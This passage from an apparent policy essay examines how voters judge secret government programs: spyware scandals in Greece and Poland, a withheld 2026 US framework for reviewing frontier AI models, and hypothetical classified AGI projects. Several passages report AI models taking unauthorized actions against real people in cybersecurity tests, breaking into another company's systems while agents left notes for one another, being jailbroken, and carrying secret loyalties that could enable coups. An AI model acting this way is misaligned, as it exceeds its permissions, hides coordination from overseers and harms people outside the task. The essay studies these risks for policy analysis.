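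These results fit the wartime reaction to the atomic bomb and Byrnes's worry that Congress would investigate a failure. But respondents knew whether the operation had worked, whereas real voters usually hear about success from the officials who ordered it. Respondents also knew that no Americans had died, and the scenarios named no president or party. Finally, the survey measured approval on a seven-point scale rather than votes, and someone can rate a government half a point lower and still prefer it to the opposition.

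A later paper, *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024), suggests that officials can benefit from anonymously revealing part of a foreign policy secret, even when they do not openly take credit for the policy. Based on two survey experiments with nationally representative samples, it argues that such remarks can increase support for using force because people infer that the policy is succeeding.

Voters might also punish a secret operation that is never exposed. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that when evidence of covert action rarely comes out, an audience that sees a suspiciously good result may conclude that the government intervened secretly and penalize it as if there were proof. The government then needs a cover story to explain the result. The argument is theoretical, not a finding about real voters, and it applies only when there is a visible result,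 such as a coup abroad.

Surveillance differs from covert action because the government may be watching the voters themselves. Karpa and Rochlitz (2024), in *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions*, ran survey experiments in Russia, Germany, Turkey, the United States and Estonia. People who learned how a government could misuse digital tools became less supportive of them, both in the democracies and under authoritarian rule. The experiments measured attitudes to the tools, not how people would vote. The closest evidence on voting comes from two governments that faced elections in 2023 after spyware scandals.

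### Greece, 2023

The Greek scandal involved ordinary wiretaps as well as Predator, a commercial program that takes over a phone. The first signs came in December 2021, when Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group, reported on Predator, according to Courthouse News. In August 2022 the leader of PASOK, the third-largest party, said the state intelligence service had tapped his phone in 2021. Reuters' *Greek PM Mitsotakis wins no-confidence vote over wiretapping scandal* (2023) describes how the allegations grew to include politicians, senior military officers and journalists. The head of the intelligence service and a senior aide to Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis resigned. The government said the tap on the PASOK leader was lawful but a mistake, and denied using Predator. The government survived a no-confidence vote over the affair on 27 January 2023.

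Greeks voted on 21 May, nine months after the scandal broke. Mitsotakis's party, New Democracy, won 40.79 percent, up 0.94 points from 2019, while the main opposition party, Syriza, fell from 31.53 percent to 20.07, according to York University. LSE's *The birth of a new predominant party system* (2023) notes that this was the first time since 2000 that a governing party had increased its share after a full term. New Democracy still lacked a majority because the election used a new proportional system. Mitsotakis called a second election for 25 June, under rules that gave the leading party extra seats. His party won 40.5 percent and 158 of the 300 seats, The Brussels Times reported in *Greece Prime Minister Mitsotakis is reelected with strong majority*.

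The government won the election despite the exposure. It may have lost some votes, but nobody knows how well New Democracy would have done without the scandal. Most voters had other worries. In a survey reported in Proto Thema's *Poll* (2022), conducted a few weeks after the PASOK leader's announcement, 84.2 percent of respondents were concerned about rising costs and the coming winter. MaltaToday's *From Malta to Greece* notes that many people credited the government with an impressive economic recovery. A train crash in February 2023 killed 57 people and led to large protests, and hundreds of migrants drowned when a fishing boat sank off the coast shortly before the June vote. The government won despite both disasters, so it is not surprising that it also won despite the wiretapping.

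To punish Mitsotakis, voters also had to prefer a divided opposition whose largest party was quickly losing support. PASOK, whose leader had been a target, did gain about three points in May compared with 2019. Sympathy may have helped, but so may the collapse of Syriza, which sent many left-wing voters looking for another party.

Voters also decided before the facts were settled. In the August 2022 survey, 38 percent said that the government should resign if the surveillance proved to be illegal, but no court had found it illegal by the time of the election. A Greek court did not convict Tal Dilian, the founder of the company that sold Predator, until February 2026, almost three years after the election. He has appealed, and according to Mysterium VPN, a privacy company, prosecutors had not charged any government officials.

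New Democracy's vote did fall a year later, from 2.1 million to 1.1 million in the European Parliament election of June 2024, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *From the wreckage, a ray of hope for Greek politics*, which finds that most of the missing voters were centrists who stayed at home. Some of them may have done so because of the scandal. But turnout is usually lower in European elections than in national ones, and the result could not remove Mitsotakis from office.

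### Poland, 2023

In December 2021 Citizen Lab and the Associated Press revealed that someone had used Pegasus, an Israeli spyware product, against critics of Poland's governing party, Law and Justice. According to VSquare, an investigative news outlet, the targets included the lawyer Roman Giertych, the prosecutor Ewa Wrzosek and the opposition senator Krzysztof Brejza, whose phone the attackers hacked thirty-three times. Most of the money for the spyware came from a Justice Ministry fund for victims of crime. The party's leader, Jarosław Kaczyński, soon admitted that Poland had Pegasus but denied that the government had used it against the opposition.

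In one survey, almost two-thirds of Poles wanted the use of Pegasus clarified. CEPA, a research institute that reported the figure, doubted that the affair would bring down a government that had survived other scandals. In the election of 15 October 2023, nearly two years after the first reports, the governing Law and Justice party came first with 35.4 percent of the vote, down from 43.6 percent in 2019, but won only 194 of the 460 seats in the lower house. Three opposition groups together won 53.7 percent of the vote and 248 seats, and formed a government under Donald Tusk in December.

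Unlike Greek voters, Polish voters may have punished their government for using spyware, but after eight years of Law and Justice rule they had many other reasons to vote against it. In 2020 the constitutional court, which the party had filled with its own appointees, banned almost all abortions and set off some of the largest protests since the end of communism. Inflation passed 18 percent in early 2023. The government was fighting the European Union over judges while the EU held back billions of euros, and weeks before the vote a scandal broke over officials who had allegedly sold visas. Turnout reached about 74 percent, a record for a Polish parliamentary election since 1989. The spyware may have strengthened the opposition's argument that the party was abusing the state, but nobody can separate its effect from the effects of the disputes over courts and abortion.

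The two elections show that exposing a scandal well before a vote is not enough to make a governing party lose. Both oppositions had months to campaign on the scandal, far more than Kerry would have had if the Times had published in October 2004. In Greece, the economy was recovering and the opposition was losing support, whereas the Polish opposition was strong and could make the spyware part of a wider complaint about the government.

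The Polish result also put allies of the Pegasus targets in charge of the ministries that held the records. The new parliament set up an inquiry early in 2024, and the new justice minister began to publish figures on how many people the state had targeted. A change of government can thus reveal more about a secret program even if the program did little to cause the change. This would not have worked for Chevaline, because the incoming ministers also wanted to keep the program secret.

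### From stolen money to state secrets

Hardly anyone approves of a mayor stealing from a health program, so news of the theft can only turn voters against the mayor. But some voters may approve of a secret security program when they learn about it. Suppose a newspaper exposes a surveillance program, and 10 percent of voters turn against the government because of it while 9 percent turn toward it. The exposure has changed the votes of 19 percent of the electorate, but the government's support has fallen by only one point. An estimate of r close to zero can therefore mean that voters are divided rather than indifferent.

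*A Reasonable Expectation of Privacy?* (Hogan, 2013) summarizes a review of American polls from 1990 to 2005. Most Americans supported the specific surveillance measures that the government introduced after the 11 September attacks, even though they regarded privacy as an important right. Their support then declined steadily, especially for wiretapping. Exposing the same program might thus have lost officials few votes, or even gained them some, in 2002, and lost them more a few years later. Because the penalty depends on the public mood, an official can gain by delaying exposure until that mood improves. Hogan also notes that people are much more willing to accept spying on enemies than on their fellow citizens. If so, voters may punish a hidden weapon less than hidden domestic surveillance, although no experiment has compared the two directly.

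Brazilian voters also received a list of violations from auditors who had inspected the accounts, but when a newspaper exposes a security program, officials can dispute the description and say that the evidence in their favour is classified. People who trust the government can then keep supporting it without having to excuse what it did. An independent body with access to the classified evidence can narrow the dispute, as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board did over the collection of phone records.

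Exposed programs are not a representative sample of secret programs. Leakers tend to choose programs they think are wrong, and officials prefer to disclose successful ones. Researchers who studied only exposed programs could therefore misjudge how voters would react to the others. The Brazilian government avoided this problem by using a lottery to decide where to send its auditors.

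## The unpublished US framework for reviewing AI models and the 2026 midterm elections

In the earlier cases, voters usually learned of the programs through a leak or an official announcement, after years of knowing little or nothing about them. In 2026 the Trump administration announced a program for reviewing frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, and then refused to publish its rules. Americans voted in the midterm elections on 3 November, three months after officials finished the rules and four days after they refused, in a lawsuit, to release any part of them. Because the program was only a shallow secret, voters could object to the secrecy, but they had much less information for judging the program itself.

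### What Trump ordered

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test and design a voluntary framework.

The test, or "benchmarking process", assesses a model's advanced cyber capabilities. Officials also had to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides this after consulting other officials. The government shares its assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".

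Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. One purpose of this early access is to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Under the order, the period ends when the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer, though news reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release.

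The order uses the word "classified" only once, before "benchmarking process". Trump did not classify the framework. He also stated that this part of the order did not authorize mandatory licensing of new models, and a commentary in Lawfare, a legal publication, called the provision "conspicuously hands-off". In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the reviews were too short.

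### The export controls of June

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department directed the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Gillibrand, Schiff, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, explain that the company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours. The department did not disclose its national-security concern, which later accounts described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting a model past its safeguards. The department let a limited set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. OpenAI also limited access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June after talks with the administration.

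These events make it harder to say how voluntary the framework was. Trump's statement about licensing covered only one section of the order, and another section preserved agencies' existing legal powers. A company deciding whether to submit a model therefore knew that the government could take its products off the market by other means. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The export controls give his description some support, but they are one episode, and companies may have had their own reasons to cooperate. Voters could not have settled the question without seeing what officials told the companies.

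Americans also seem to have lost a source of information about AI models that June. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models and had published some of its findings, including an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in May. On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the center. In his *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, cited reports of a directive to stop publishing its findings and asked the White House to let the center publish where possible. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal linked the directive to concern that advanced models could help people launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

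The British government's AI Security Institute continued to publish, so American voters could read its findings about American models even though their own government's center had reportedly received orders to publish nothing. The institute reported that during cybersecurity tests in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken 17 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards, so these results are a poor guide to ordinary use. But their publication shows that a government can release worrying findings about a model without releasing its tests.

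### A rulebook for the companies

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline, but would not say what was in it or who had seen it. The official told Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

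The next day officials went over the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whose word "baffling" appears in the title, objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The companies under review had therefore helped shape the rules and could learn what they were, but most legislators, smaller companies and voters could not.

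According to leaked details that Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national-security risks. A person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. During a review, the company must keep the model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

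These accounts come from anonymous sources, but if they are right, voters had much to debate. The open-weight exclusion would exempt the Chinese models that most worry US officials. Spreading the reviews across several agencies would also make it hard to know whom to blame for a bad review.

On 3 August Gillibrand and her four colleagues, all Democrats, sent nine questions to the White House chief of staff and five other senior officials. They asked what standards the administration used to restrict a model, what legal authority it had, which officials made the decisions, and how a company could challenge one. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. One of the five was Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. He asked who was making the decisions, so he had probably not learned this in secret briefings, though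 he may also have wanted the answer on the public record.

The senators could at least publish their questions, unlike Jay Rockefeller when he objected to Bush's surveillance in 2003. Their 2026 letter also described a harm that voters could understand. It argued that customers would turn to Chinese models if the government could suspend American ones without warning or explanation. The senators noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension. Their argument is reasonable, but the rise in share price is weak evidence that customers switched.

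### Thirty records, sixty pages

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit often critical of Trump, asked four agencies for the framework's text in its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026). It also asked for the names of the companies involved and the legal authority behind the framework, but not for the tests. It made similar requests about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse in which agencies and AI companies together find and fix software flaws.

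The group sued on 1 September, before any of the agencies had released a record. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), it asked a federal judge to order the agencies to release all non-exempt records by the end of the month. It argued that the request was urgent because Congress was debating a law that GOLD EAGLE depended on, new models were already going through the secret review, and California legislators and private investors would soon have to make their own decisions. The midterms were not among its main reasons, although it cited a 2006 case in which a judge ordered the release of White House visitor records before that year's midterms.

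The government replied on 30 October, the Friday before the election. It declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on the small news site Bot Mutiny, summarizes the letter and the accompanying index of records, which Protect Democracy posted online. The agencies had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld every page.

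| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding them |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of internal advice and deliberation |
| A draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | The confidentiality of internal advice and deliberation |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the 2015 law and commercial confidentiality |

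The index showed that officials had been approving trusted partners since 25 June, five weeks before the framework was ready, and were still doing so in mid-September. In response to the request for the framework's legal authority, the agencies listed no finished legal opinion, only the draft order, which included discussion of their authority. That is little legal documentation for a program that can affect when companies release their most valuable products, though other records may exist because Protect Democracy had narrowed its request in September.

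The national-security claim is hard to reconcile with what officials had said earlier. That exemption covers only properly classified information, but Trump's order had classified only the benchmarking, and in August the White House official had answered questions about the framework by discussing unclassified matters. Officials may have classified the framework later, or it may contain some classified details, such as the threshold. If it has only a few such details, the law requires the government to release whatever it can reasonably separate from them. The government claimed that it could not separate anything, which is hard to believe because the seven pages presumably repeat parts of the published order, such as the 30-day limit. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the claim by 6 November.

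The reply came so late that Protect Democracy had almost no chance of getting a judge to examine the government's reasons before people voted. The timing does not show that officials were trying to influence the election, since they had refused to publish the framework since August and withholding it again gave voters little new to react to.

### What needs to stay secret?

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A detailed test of a model's ability to break into computers could show attackers which methods work. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to answer them, making its score a poor measure of its other abilities. A developer that knew the exact threshold could also adjust a model to score just below it and avoid review. The list of trusted partners is sensitive too, because hackers who wanted an unreleased model might try to steal it from a hospital or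 bank whose security is weaker than the developer's. The Congressional Research Service also warned that storing sensitive details about models in government systems could make those systems targets.

However, the risk that developers will train for the tests is a reason to keep the tests from developers, not from voters, who cannot train a frontier model. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers, who have the motive and the means to exploit them. Hiding the rules from the public while discussing them with the companies does not reduce this risk.

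Critics of the secrecy mostly accepted that the government should not publish everything. In their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organizations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress, agreed that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework. They asked for its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Protect Democracy asked for the rules, the participants and the legal authority, and the senators allowed for a classified annex. Like Wyden and Udall in 2011, these critics wanted the government to publish its rules but not its operations.

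Most of this information would help an attacker little. The government could publish who decides whether a model is covered, how a company can appeal, and what an organization must do to become a trusted partner. It could also name the companies that submit models and say how many partners there are without identifying each hospital or bank. The standard for covered models is harder to publish, because a precise description could reveal the threshold. Officials could still describe in general terms the kind of ability that concerns them and keep the test questions and passing scores classified.

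Under this division, the public still cannot judge whether the benchmarks are relevant or any good, a problem Aya Ibrahim raises in a quote in AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Publishing the benchmarks would make them less useful, but the government could let independent experts with security clearances examine them and report their conclusions, as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board did for the phone-records program.

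Chinen's rule is that citizens should discount a plea of secrecy when officials answer hard questions badly. It fits this case well because people knew the framework existed and could ask about it. In August the White House official defended the secrecy without claiming that publication would be dangerous. In October the government claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It may have had reasons it could not explain in public, but it did not explain why this danger applied to the whole document. Voters therefore had good grounds to doubt that the whole framework needed to stay secret.

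### An accord and a task force before the vote

The administration was much more public about its other AI policies that autumn. On 29 September it announced the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On the same day Trump signed an order to replace the official term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

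On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter and commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models and accountability for them. The task force has 120 days to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. If the count starts at the first meeting, the deadline falls in February 2027, three months after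 the election.

The announcements showed voters that the administration preferred voluntary agreements to regulation, and which officials would lead its work on AI. But the administration was withholding the one document that would have shown how such an agreement worked in practice. This resembles the selective disclosure of earlier cases, although there is no evidence that officials planned the announcements for the campaign, and the risks were urgent enough to explain why they acted that autumn.

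Putting an intelligence official in charge could also make future decisions harder for voters to follow. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had argued in August that AI governance belonged in a civilian agency, where people could see and question it. She was co-sponsoring the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put federal oversight of frontier models under civilian leadership. Voters could compare her proposal with the administration's choice without seeing any classified tests.

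### What voters could judge on 3 November

| What voters must know | What was public | What remained hidden |
|---|---|---|
| That someone made a decision | Trump's order, the completion of the framework and the June export controls | Which models officials had reviewed under the framework and what they had concluded |
| Who made it | Trump's responsibility for the program and the NSA director's role in deciding which models it covered | The officials who conducted the reviews and the trusted partners who got early access |
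| What it cost | The 18 days of controls on Anthropic's models | The conditions companies had accepted and any delays to their products |
| How it turned out | Hacking incidents that companies had disclosed | Whether the reviews had found or missed serious dangers |

Several incidents that summer gave voters some idea of the risks. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed three similar incidents, and Meta disclosed one in August. These were failures of the companies' own controls during testing, so they could not show whether the government's reviews worked. Voters would not necessarily have learned much from a summer without incidents either, because it could have meant that officials had caught the dangerous models or that nobody had used one for a major attack.

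The incidents pointed to a possible weakness in the framework. Nolan reported that officials wanted companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. But OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face break-in to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. A review that starts shortly before launch would come too late to prevent an accident earlier in development. The framework may have dealt with this in some other way, but voters and rival candidates could not check, so they could not properly debate what may have been its most important limitation.

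In the earlier deterrence inequality, q is the chance that an official's act comes out before the vote. For the program as a whole, q was 1 because Trump had announced it, but it was probably close to zero for most individual decisions. If an official cleared a well-connected company for early access and refused a better-qualified one, voters were unlikely to find out. In its August request, Protect Democracy worried that political donations might influence such decisions. It cited a Wall Street Journal report about Trump's interest in how much companies gave, but offered no evidence that a donation had influenced the choice of a trusted partner. The secrecy left the suspicion unresolved, which is also unfair to officials who chose partners honestly.

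### AI and the midterm results

Some Americans did vote directly on an AI-related question. Measures to ban data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, were on the 3 November ballot in Alhambra, California, and Emporia, Kansas, according to Bot Mutiny. Ohio's supreme court ordered a special election on a ban in Trenton. Voters can judge a data centre much more easily than a secret review, because they know where it would be, can find out how much land it would take, and can vote before it is built. But a vote against a local data centre doesn't show whether the voter thinks the NSA should decide which models need review.

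The Democrats' victory in both chambers of Congress is poor evidence of what voters thought about the framework. Trump was not on the ballot, and the dispute did not divide the parties neatly, because Budd and several conservative organizations also wanted more openness. Polls about the framework would need careful reading, as the surveillance polls did, because a question that mentioned cyberattacks would probably get more support for secrecy than one that mentioned favoured companies.

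Still, the opposition was freer to use the issue than Dewey was in 1944. Any candidate could promise to make the administration publish the framework, and voters could judge that promise without knowing what the framework contained. Two of the five Democrats who had written to the administration, Warner of Virginia and Chris Coons of Delaware, held seats up for election that November, so voters in those states had a public record of their senator's position.

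The new Congress could still find out how officials choose trusted partners and decide which models to review. From January, Democratic committee chairs can hold public hearings on the framework and subpoena it, as the new Polish parliament investigated Pegasus after the 2023 election. The administration could resist by citing classification or executive privilege, and a court fight might last well into the 2028 presidential campaign.

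## What a classified AGI project would leave for voters to judge

Under the 2026 review framework, private companies build frontier models and the government examines some of them. Since 2024 several writers and one official commission have proposed that the US government take charge of building them too, as it did with the atomic bomb, or predicted that it will. The goal would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, or superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses them. As of December 2026, the public knows of no classified government project to build either. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project, is a public Energy Department program that applies AI to scientific research. A small secret project could go unnoticed, but a full-scale one would be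 much harder to hide, for reasons its own advocates explain.

### The proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known forecast of a government AGI project in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter "The Project", he predicted that the government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. The companies might work with the Pentagon much as Boeing does, without the state owning them.

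Aschenbrenner thinks that startups cannot keep Chinese spies out and that no chief executive should command what would be, at least at first, the most powerful military weapon. He objects to private command partly because voters can remove a president but not the head of OpenAI, and because courts, laws and military custom have restrained governments for centuries. In a footnote he writes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and adds, "We probably shouldn't repeat that here." In fact, seven legislators and Vice President Wallace knew about it, but his conclusion is sensible. He suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials, so the public would know that the project existed, though its contents would be secret.

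In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked lawmakers to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. According to MeriTalk, this was the first of its 32 recommendations. The commission wanted wartime speed and money, but its recommendation did not call for secrecy. Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) described a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China. If that desire lasts, voters who oppose a project may have no major candidate to support, as British voters had none who opposed Chevaline.

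The most detailed plan is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI. It draws on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence officers and constitutional lawyers. The report concludes that the Energy Department would probably have to oversee a national project while private companies did the daily work, and that the project would need to carry out operations against China's AI programs from the beginning. The published version blacks out passages on how the United States might delay Chinese progress, so readers already cannot judge part of the plan.

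Harris and Harris take such a project seriously, but they warn that an official whom a president appoints for four years might end up with more power than any leader in history. Because nobody could correct too great a concentration of power afterwards, they argue, the government would need checks in place before the system became powerful. They suggest learning from the rules for launching nuclear weapons, and letting overseers question researchers directly because company executives filter what officials hear. But they leave the main problem, how to keep the project's leaders democratically accountable, on a list of questions for its designers to answer.

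### Other ways to involve the state

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang oppose a Manhattan Project for AGI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) because they expect rivals to resist it. A country that saw the United States about to gain lasting dominance would have reason to sabotage the project, through cyberattacks or even attacks on data centres. Harris and Harris agree, but reply that a private company close to superintelligence would also invite sabotage. Their reply is fair, but a declared national project would make it clearer to rivals how the government meant to use the result.

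In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) call for a large national program modelled on Apollo, the civilian program that put people on the Moon. Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4 percent of American economic output a year, which would be about $100 billion today. They argue that secret military work would feed public suspicion of AI, and that the country will gain more by spreading AI through the economy than by looking for a single decisive weapon. Apollo also gave voters much more to judge than the Manhattan Project did. When a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test in January 1967, the country knew at once, and Congress held hearings while the program was still under way.

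In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) questions how far the nuclear comparison holds. A president who launches missiles kills people directly, whereas a company that releases an AI model does harm mainly through people who misuse it. She still finds the comparison useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility.

Other analysts doubt that there will be a single project. The leading companies are worth too much for the government to buy easily, and officials can get most of what they want through contracts, inspections, export controls and limits on customers. The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models and the review framework fit this forecast of gradual control better than Aschenbrenner's, although the period he wrote about is only beginning. Voters might find gradual control harder to judge than a declared project, because no founding law or large appropriation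 would mark when the government had taken charge, and each step could look like ordinary regulation.

Public ownership does not have to mean secrecy either. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes turning the two companies into public laboratories if investors abandon them. Congress would oversee the research, local or regional bodies would run the data centres like water or power utilities, and the models would be open and transparent. The laboratories would try to make AI useful to the public instead of pursuing AGI. Voters could judge them by their budgets, their published work and their own experience of the products. But public ownership would not guarantee any of this, since Los Alamos is also a national laboratory and much of its work is classified.

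### What voters could see

Even a classified project would need money, buildings, electricity and staff, and it might produce something to sell.

| What voters could see | What it would suggest | How officials could disguise it |
|---|---|---|
| Large budgets | Heavy government spending on computing | Divide the money among vague headings, or have private investors pay |
| New data centres | Where the work might be | Rent part of a company's existing centre |
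| Power use | The rough scale of the computing | Mix it with the power that ordinary commercial work uses |
| Departing researchers | A new employer that does not publish | Leave them on their companies' payrolls |
| Released products | The least that the builders can do | Release older or weaker models and keep the best |

The cost of a classified AGI project would be hard to hide if the government paid it. Harris and Harris cite a forecast that the largest cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, most of it for AI. That is almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary spending, and they think a secure national project would cost significantly more. A vague budget heading like the wartime "Expediting Production" could not hide such a sum. However, they doubt that the government could pay for everything, and suggest attracting private investors with a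 share of the profits. Much of the cost would then never appear in the federal budget. They also favour "no-year" funding, which a project can keep from one year to the next, though they acknowledge that Congress gives up some of its power by granting it. Representatives would then vote on the project less often, which would leave voters with less to judge.

Everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that a superintelligence project would use too much energy to conceal from foreign governments. Intelligence specialists told them that spreading the computers over several states would not help, because the communication links between sites would be too vulnerable. These are good reasons to think China would discover a large new site, but weaker reasons to think American voters would. A foreign intelligence service has satellites, hackers and informants, whereas someone who drives past a data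 centre cannot tell which models it trains. Similarly, people near Oak Ridge in 1944 could see the plants without knowing what they were for. If the project used a company's existing computers, there might be nothing new to see.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A similar silence would be weaker evidence of a secret AGI project today, because AI companies already keep many of their best methods to themselves.

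Products can mislead because the public sees them late. In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, guessed in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that three to nine months usually pass between a new ability first appearing inside a company and its public announcement. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to keep their system secret for longer while using it to build more powerful ones. Voters who tried the latest product would then learn only what the project could do some time ago.

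### What would stay hidden

Voters could not see what the best system could do, so they could not tell whether the project was years from its goal or had already reached it. They might not hear about accidents either. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explains in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a model could become dangerous before it finished training, and that the technical staff would be the first to know.

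Voters would also not learn which options officials had rejected. Situational Awareness describes a case in which safety tests give ambiguous results and the project's leaders consider delaying the next round of training by three months, while intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. A reasonable president could decide either way. If the president rejected the delay, voters would not hear about the proposal or the decision, and a rival candidate could not promise to decide differently.

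The system's goals and loyalties may matter even more. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Advanced AI could do much of their work instead. Leaders might openly build systems that obey them personally, give systems secret loyalties that testers fail to find, or keep the most powerful AI abilities to themselves. People outside the project might be unable to tell whether a system obeyed the law or the president.

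Kokotajlo lists similar questions that a project's leaders would have to settle. Should the system always follow instructions, or should it refuse and alert the public if its operators seem corrupt? Whose side should it take if the government and the company disagree? An ordinary voter could have a reasonable opinion about these questions without knowing how to train a model, but in a classified project a few people would answer them in private.

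It might also be unclear who commanded the system. The president or a board could have formal authority over it, but whoever could type instructions into it might control it in practice. Harris and Harris warn that automated research could leave a company's most advanced work under the control of a few people or even one. They suggest that nobody should be able to consult a highly persuasive system alone.

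Giving more people clearance would not solve all these problems. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), the law professor Ashley Deeks argues that the government's use of AI in national security combines two kinds of opacity. Classification hides what officials are doing, and the AI's complexity hides why it produces a given result, sometimes even from its users. Her book covers military and intelligence uses of AI, not a project to build AGI, but such a project would have both kinds of opacity. In a largely favourable review, *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) finds the book most valuable on how this opacity impedes lawyers and legislators in practice.

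In Stellar Wind, Philbin and Goldsmith could compare Yoo's legal opinions with what the NSA was doing and see that they did not match. A lawyer reviewing an AI system might have full access and still not know what it had learned to do. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an extract from Deeks's book, notes that officials had already misunderstood ordinary NSA surveillance tools and misdescribed them to the surveillance court. Deeks expects such mistakes to become common with AI, and power to shift from lawyers and policymakers to engineers.

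Secrecy already makes it hard to tell who is responsible for a mistake, as when outsiders cannot learn whether the Pentagon or the CIA carried out a drone strike. With an AI system, blame could also fall on the people who chose its data, trained it, sold it or used it, and there is no settled way to divide it among them. Deeks calls this combination "double unaccountability". Private contractors make it worse because the Freedom of Information Act does not cover them, so a group like Protect Democracy could not use the act to get their internal records directly.

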